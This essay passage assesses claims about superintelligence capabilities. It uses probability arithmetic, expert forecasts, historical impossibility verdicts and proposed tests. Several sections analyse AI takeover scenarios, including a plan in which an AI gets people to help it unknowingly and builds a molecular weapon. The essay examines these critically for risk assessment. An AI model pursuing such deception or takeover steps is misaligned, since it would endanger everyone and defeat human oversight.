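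The accusation is much less convincing for claims about abilities, because abilities usually appear by degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters could turn out to be wrong within a few years. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts the novel-like part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a fictional AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis and later takes over the world. Claude and Alpöge have since proved the hypothesis, so that part of the story is no longer far-fetched. But the proof is hardly any evidence about the steps of the takeover, and Kraus also points out that intelligence is not the same as power and that people could have made almost every one of those steps harder.

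### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky answered the demand for details in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), long before the book. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is better at chess than some other grandmaster if you cannot predict either player's moves. It means that you expect Kasparov to win, and a loss would count against your belief. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you cannot predict the turns but can be confident that you will arrive.

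This is a good answer to the objection that a prediction without a plan is empty, but it works for Kasparov and the driver because we know what they are trying to do and how well they usually do it. As one commenter pointed out, we can predict that Kasparov will win because his record shows that he beats ordinary masters. We can assume a particular goal for a superintelligence, but we can't assume a record of success. Chess programs have ratings based on thousands of games, and nothing comparable exists for curing diseases or winning wars.

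The goal also has to be achievable. Kasparov could not win with only a king, because the rules make it impossible. The chess example shows that a better player will probably find a win if there is one, but it doesn't show whether a win exists, which is often what people disagree about.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* uses an example from family life. The reviewer, a parent, writes that young children are astonished when adults work out what happened from a pool of glue on the floor, more on a five-year-old's hands and glue missing from the garage. Children get caught because they don't know what will give them away, and adults facing a superintelligence might be in the same position. But parents also have the keys, the money and greater physical strength, so their success doesn't show what intelligence could do without those advantages.

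### Chains of steps and choices of routes

Many predictions about superintelligence describe a plan with several steps. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Each figure has to be the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. People often forget this and multiply numbers that are too low. A mind that had already managed four very hard steps would probably be good at the fifth. In the extreme case, all five steps depend on a single ability, and if the system has an 80 per cent chance of having that ability, the whole plan also has an 80 per cent chance of working.

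Having several routes to the same goal raises the odds. If there are ten routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But if all ten depend on the same uncertain fact, they may stand or fall together, and then the chance is only 10 per cent. The truth often lies in between:

| What the ten routes have in common | Chance that at least one works |
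|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| A shared condition with a 50% chance; each route then has a 20% chance | 45% |
| A shared condition with a 20% chance; each route then has a 50% chance | 20% |
| Everything | 10% |

In every row, each route taken alone has a 10 per cent chance.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had both kinds of uncertainty. Its leaders did not know the best way to obtain the material for a bomb, so they funded several methods of enriching uranium and also the production of plutonium. One method could fail without the others failing, but all of them would have been useless if each splitting nucleus had released too few neutrons to split others.

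The same arithmetic helps in assessing titotal's verdict on Yudkowsky's best-known takeover plan, that at least one of its five steps is more than 99 per cent likely to be intractable without extensive trials. Roughly, the system would have to get people to help it unknowingly, design a molecular machine, use it to build a better one, turn the result into a weapon, and make the weapon work everywhere at once. titotal thinks the first step is easy, mistakes in the third would do little harm, and each of the others is probably or very likely impossible without trials.

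Suppose those judgements mean chances of 95, 20, 90, 25 and 25 per cent. The product is about 1 per cent, which fits the verdict. But the last two steps require much the same skill as the second, predicting how complicated matter will behave. If success at the second step raised the chances of the last two to 60 per cent each, the product would be about 6 per cent. The plan would still probably fail, but the odds against it would be about 15 to 1 rather than 99 to 1.

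Anyone who is 99 per cent confident in a conclusion also has to allow for a mistake in the argument behind it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that titotal's reasoning is seriously flawed, and the plan would have a 20 per cent chance of working in that case, this possibility alone adds two percentage points to the plan's chance of working. The same applies to people who are 99 per cent sure of disaster.

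Defenders of the plan usually answer that it is only an example. The Argument reports that Yudkowsky and Soares stress this about the scenario in their book, since the smartest entity would have many ways to win. titotal agrees that refuting one plan does not rule out all of them. A hundred independent plans with a 1 per cent chance each would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. But if all hundred require a biological or molecular design that works without testing, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone could produce one, the total cannot exceed 5 per cent. A defender who appeals to other plans therefore has to say which of them avoid relying on an untested design. Plans that allow time for experiments avoid this, but they are slower and give people more chances to notice.

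### What experts expect

Expert opinion may be a poor substitute for calculation. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91 per cent of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of their disagreement was about the future.

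Anthropic's staff deserve to be taken seriously because they see models that the public has not seen. But people who expect great things from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and they profit if others share their expectations. Staff surveys can also be poor evidence because of their sample size or the way the questions are framed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined a different survey, in which Anthropic had asked its staff about their use of a model. METR judged that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly for these two reasons.

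Outside forecasters expect slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, thought this about 80 per cent likely. Assuming it happens this century, their median date was 2047 and the AI experts' was 2050. The institute also asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

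Small changes in wording can change what such results mean. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the institute's expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI independently developing new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misdescribed the panel's answers, and the organisers later corrected the description. The question had also offered only three scenarios, with no way to reject them all.

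Respondents to these surveys estimated when AI will reach some level, not what it could do once far beyond it, so the surveys give no direct evidence about what a superintelligence could accomplish. Experts in any field judge best when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and nobody has had feedback about superintelligence. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and are poor at predicting when AI will reach a milestone. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right that a machine could do it, but it took forty years.

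Forecasters must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. Some experts doubted that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 because people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in any one year is about 1 in 1,300, but there were two in 2026. The record of unaided mathematicians was a poor guide to what mathematicians could do with AI, and we may be just as wrong if we use AI's record in mathematics to predict what it will do in medicine.

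### Verdicts of impossibility that failed

People who make bold claims about superintelligence often cite experts who wrongly called something impossible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech about experiments that turned one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, records his warning that anyone who looked to such changes for a source of power was talking "the merest moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, who was in London, read about the speech and within weeks thought of the chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. The first reactor to use this idea ran nine years later.

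Rutherford had good reasons for what he said. Experimenters were firing protons at atoms, nearly all the protons missed, and the machines used far more energy than the reactions released. By one newspaper's account, he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available. He should perhaps have been more careful, since in the same speech he predicted that the neutron would be a very powerful tool for research. He had also met such disbelief himself when, as *Atomic Transmutation* recalls, Lord Kelvin read his book on radioactivity in 1907 and still refused to believe that elements could change.

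Other experts made the same kind of mistake. In 1940 *Scientific American* told readers not to worry about a uranium explosion, because the reaction died out in natural uranium. The essay *Don't Worry* points out that engineers can change the conditions. They slowed the neutrons down to make a reactor, and separated out a rarer form of uranium to make a bomb. The essay argues that evidence gathered under known conditions can show that something is impossible if, for instance, nobody can change those conditions.

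Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* includes the neutrino. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls correctly calculated that this particle could pass through an enormous thickness of solid matter without hitting anything, but they wrongly concluded that nobody could ever detect one. Nuclear reactors later produced so many neutrinos that a few were bound to hit something, and physicists detected them in 1956.

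### How much should a remembered failure count?

These stories are good evidence that experts can be wrong, but they give little indication of how often. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird (2020) objects that people who collect such cases have a biased sample because they remember the failures. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence changes the odds on a claim, makes the objection precise.

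Suppose experts have declared 1,000 things impossible, and we want to know whether they are wrong 20 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. Our evidence is that someone can name a famous mistake. At a 20 per cent error rate, at least one mistake is practically certain. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly one, so the famous mistake barely changes the odds.

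A fair sample would be far more informative. If someone picked 20 verdicts at random and found four wrong, that result would be about 5,000 times more probable at an error rate of 20 per cent than at 1 per cent. The sample would have to include correct verdicts, which make duller stories, such as the French Academy of Sciences' decision in 1775 to stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines.

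A forecaster can also be right to give a low probability to something that then happens. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi told a colleague that there was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent, that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Splitting uranium did release them, but Aird notes that we would need many more of Fermi's forecasts to know whether he was a poor forecaster. Yudkowsky suggests in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* that the estimate may have been reasonable, since nuclear weapons came close to being impossible.

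Aird also gives less weight to Rutherford's case because his speech prompted Szilard's discovery. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery, and that this shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter is right about this case, but we can't infer from one case how often such things happen.

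Remembered successes are also weak evidence of how often bold reasoning from little evidence works. So many people have tried it that a famous success like Einstein's would be almost as likely if such reasoning rarely worked as if it often did. Even an impressive new success supports a claim only to the extent that the success was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore strong evidence that machines can extend human mathematics, but only weak evidence that a superintelligence could do without clinical trials. If the likelihood ratio for the claim about trials is 1.2, someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance before the proof should now give it about 12 per cent.

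### Six tests

A claim about what a superintelligence could do deserves more confidence the more of these it has:

1. **A named feat.** "Transform medicine" could mean almost anything, while "cure type 1 diabetes in most patients" is clear enough to test.
2. **Stated resources.** These include data, computing power, equipment and time, as well as any people who would resist.
3. **A calculation or an existence proof.** Either can show that the feat is physically possible, as in exploratory engineering.
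4. **A known path.** Someone should be able to outline how to get there from present tools and say which steps are uncertain.
5. **A comparable record.** The record should cover similar tasks and count the failures as well as the successes.
6. **A result that would count against it.** The person making the claim should name this result in advance.

A claim can lack several of these and still be true. Nobody in 1960 could have outlined a path to public-key cryptography, although it needed no new observations. Believers in superintelligence will object most to the fourth test, since a better mind should find paths that people cannot see. The objection is fair, and a strong record can partly make up for a missing path, as it does for Kasparov. A claim with neither a path nor a record has little support beyond the general idea that a superintelligence would be very clever.

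### Three claims graded

The tests give very different results for three claims that people might make about a superintelligence:

| Test | Prove many open theorems | Predict any material's band gap to within 1% | Develop new medicines without human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named feat | Yes, if someone lists the theorems | Yes | Only if someone names the disease and the benefit |
| Stated resources | Computers and a library | Needs a limit on computing time | Needs a rule about laboratory and animal tests |
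| Calculation or existence proof | AI has already done it | None | Good medicines exist, but not a way to be sure of them untested |
| Known path | Search, then check by computer | Partial | Only for close relatives of tested medicines |
| Comparable record | Strong | Typical errors over ten times too large | Most drugs that enter human trials fail |
| Result that would count against it | Long failure by much better systems | One material that the method gets wrong | Poor forecasts of trial results |

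The claim that a superintelligence could prove many theorems that today's mathematicians cannot is well supported. It does not extend to every open problem, because some statements may have no proof, and AI made progress on only about 9 per cent of the problems in OpenAI's large collection.

The claim about band gaps, which determine properties like the colour of an LED, is clear but poorly supported. A single wrong prediction would refute it. It could still be true of every material that anyone wants to use, since the strongest arguments against it concern specially designed cases. Testing it would require more consistent measurements than laboratories now publish.

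Manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines every year. Because earlier versions have a long record in people, regulators accept the new ones without requiring another large trial of whether they prevent illness. A superintelligence could probably extend this practice to many more medicines that closely resemble tested ones.

The claim that a superintelligence could predict without experiments whether a wholly new kind of medicine is safe is speculation. In 2006, six healthy men in London took an antibody called TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule that the antibody acts on in people. A more intelligent researcher might have suspected a problem, but somebody had to examine the cells to discover this difference.

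Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the harm affects fewer than about 3 in n people. Ruling out a fatal reaction that affects one person in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people. Most trials are much smaller, so doctors already rely partly on what happens after a drug goes on sale.

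Developers could test this claim before any superintelligence exists by having an AI system predict the results of several hundred clinical trials, including side effects, and locking the predictions away until the trials end. If the system were almost always right, even about new kinds of drug, there would be a strong case for skipping some trials. If better models kept predicting hardly more accurately than guesses based on the usual success rates for such drugs, that would count heavily against the claim.

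### Evidence for acting and evidence for believing

When a claim is about catastrophe, people sometimes say we should not wait for such evidence. The Argument illustrates Yudkowsky's view with a plane that has a 50–50 chance of crashing if it takes off. In this example, you ground the plane before asking engineers whether the problem is real.

The reasoning also works for much smaller chances. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Suppose grounding the plane for a day costs $100,000 and a crash would cost $1 billion. The airline should ground the plane if the chance of a crash is greater than 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the airline should ground it while still believing that it would almost certainly have landed safely.

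When the stakes are high, less evidence is needed to justify acting on a claim, but believing it still requires just as much. The claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone is no more probable because the outcome would be terrible. Kraus, for example, judges that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case, but also that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

This reasoning has a limit, because anyone can make L enormous by telling a sufficiently terrible story. If a large L were enough to justify acting, we would have to act on every such story, even when two of them called for opposite actions. Yudkowsky, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, rejects planning one's life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff, but warns that people often call a chance tiny when it is not. Precautions can also do great harm. If stopping AI research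 delayed cures for common diseases, C would include the people who died waiting, so a worldwide ban needs much stronger evidence than a safety test does.

Yudkowsky's example of a chance that was not tiny is Fermi's 10 per cent estimate for a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used it to look for neutrons. A 10 per cent chance was more than enough reason to spend that much on the experiment. They saw flashes that meant neutrons were coming out, which gave them their first reason to believe that a chain reaction was likely.
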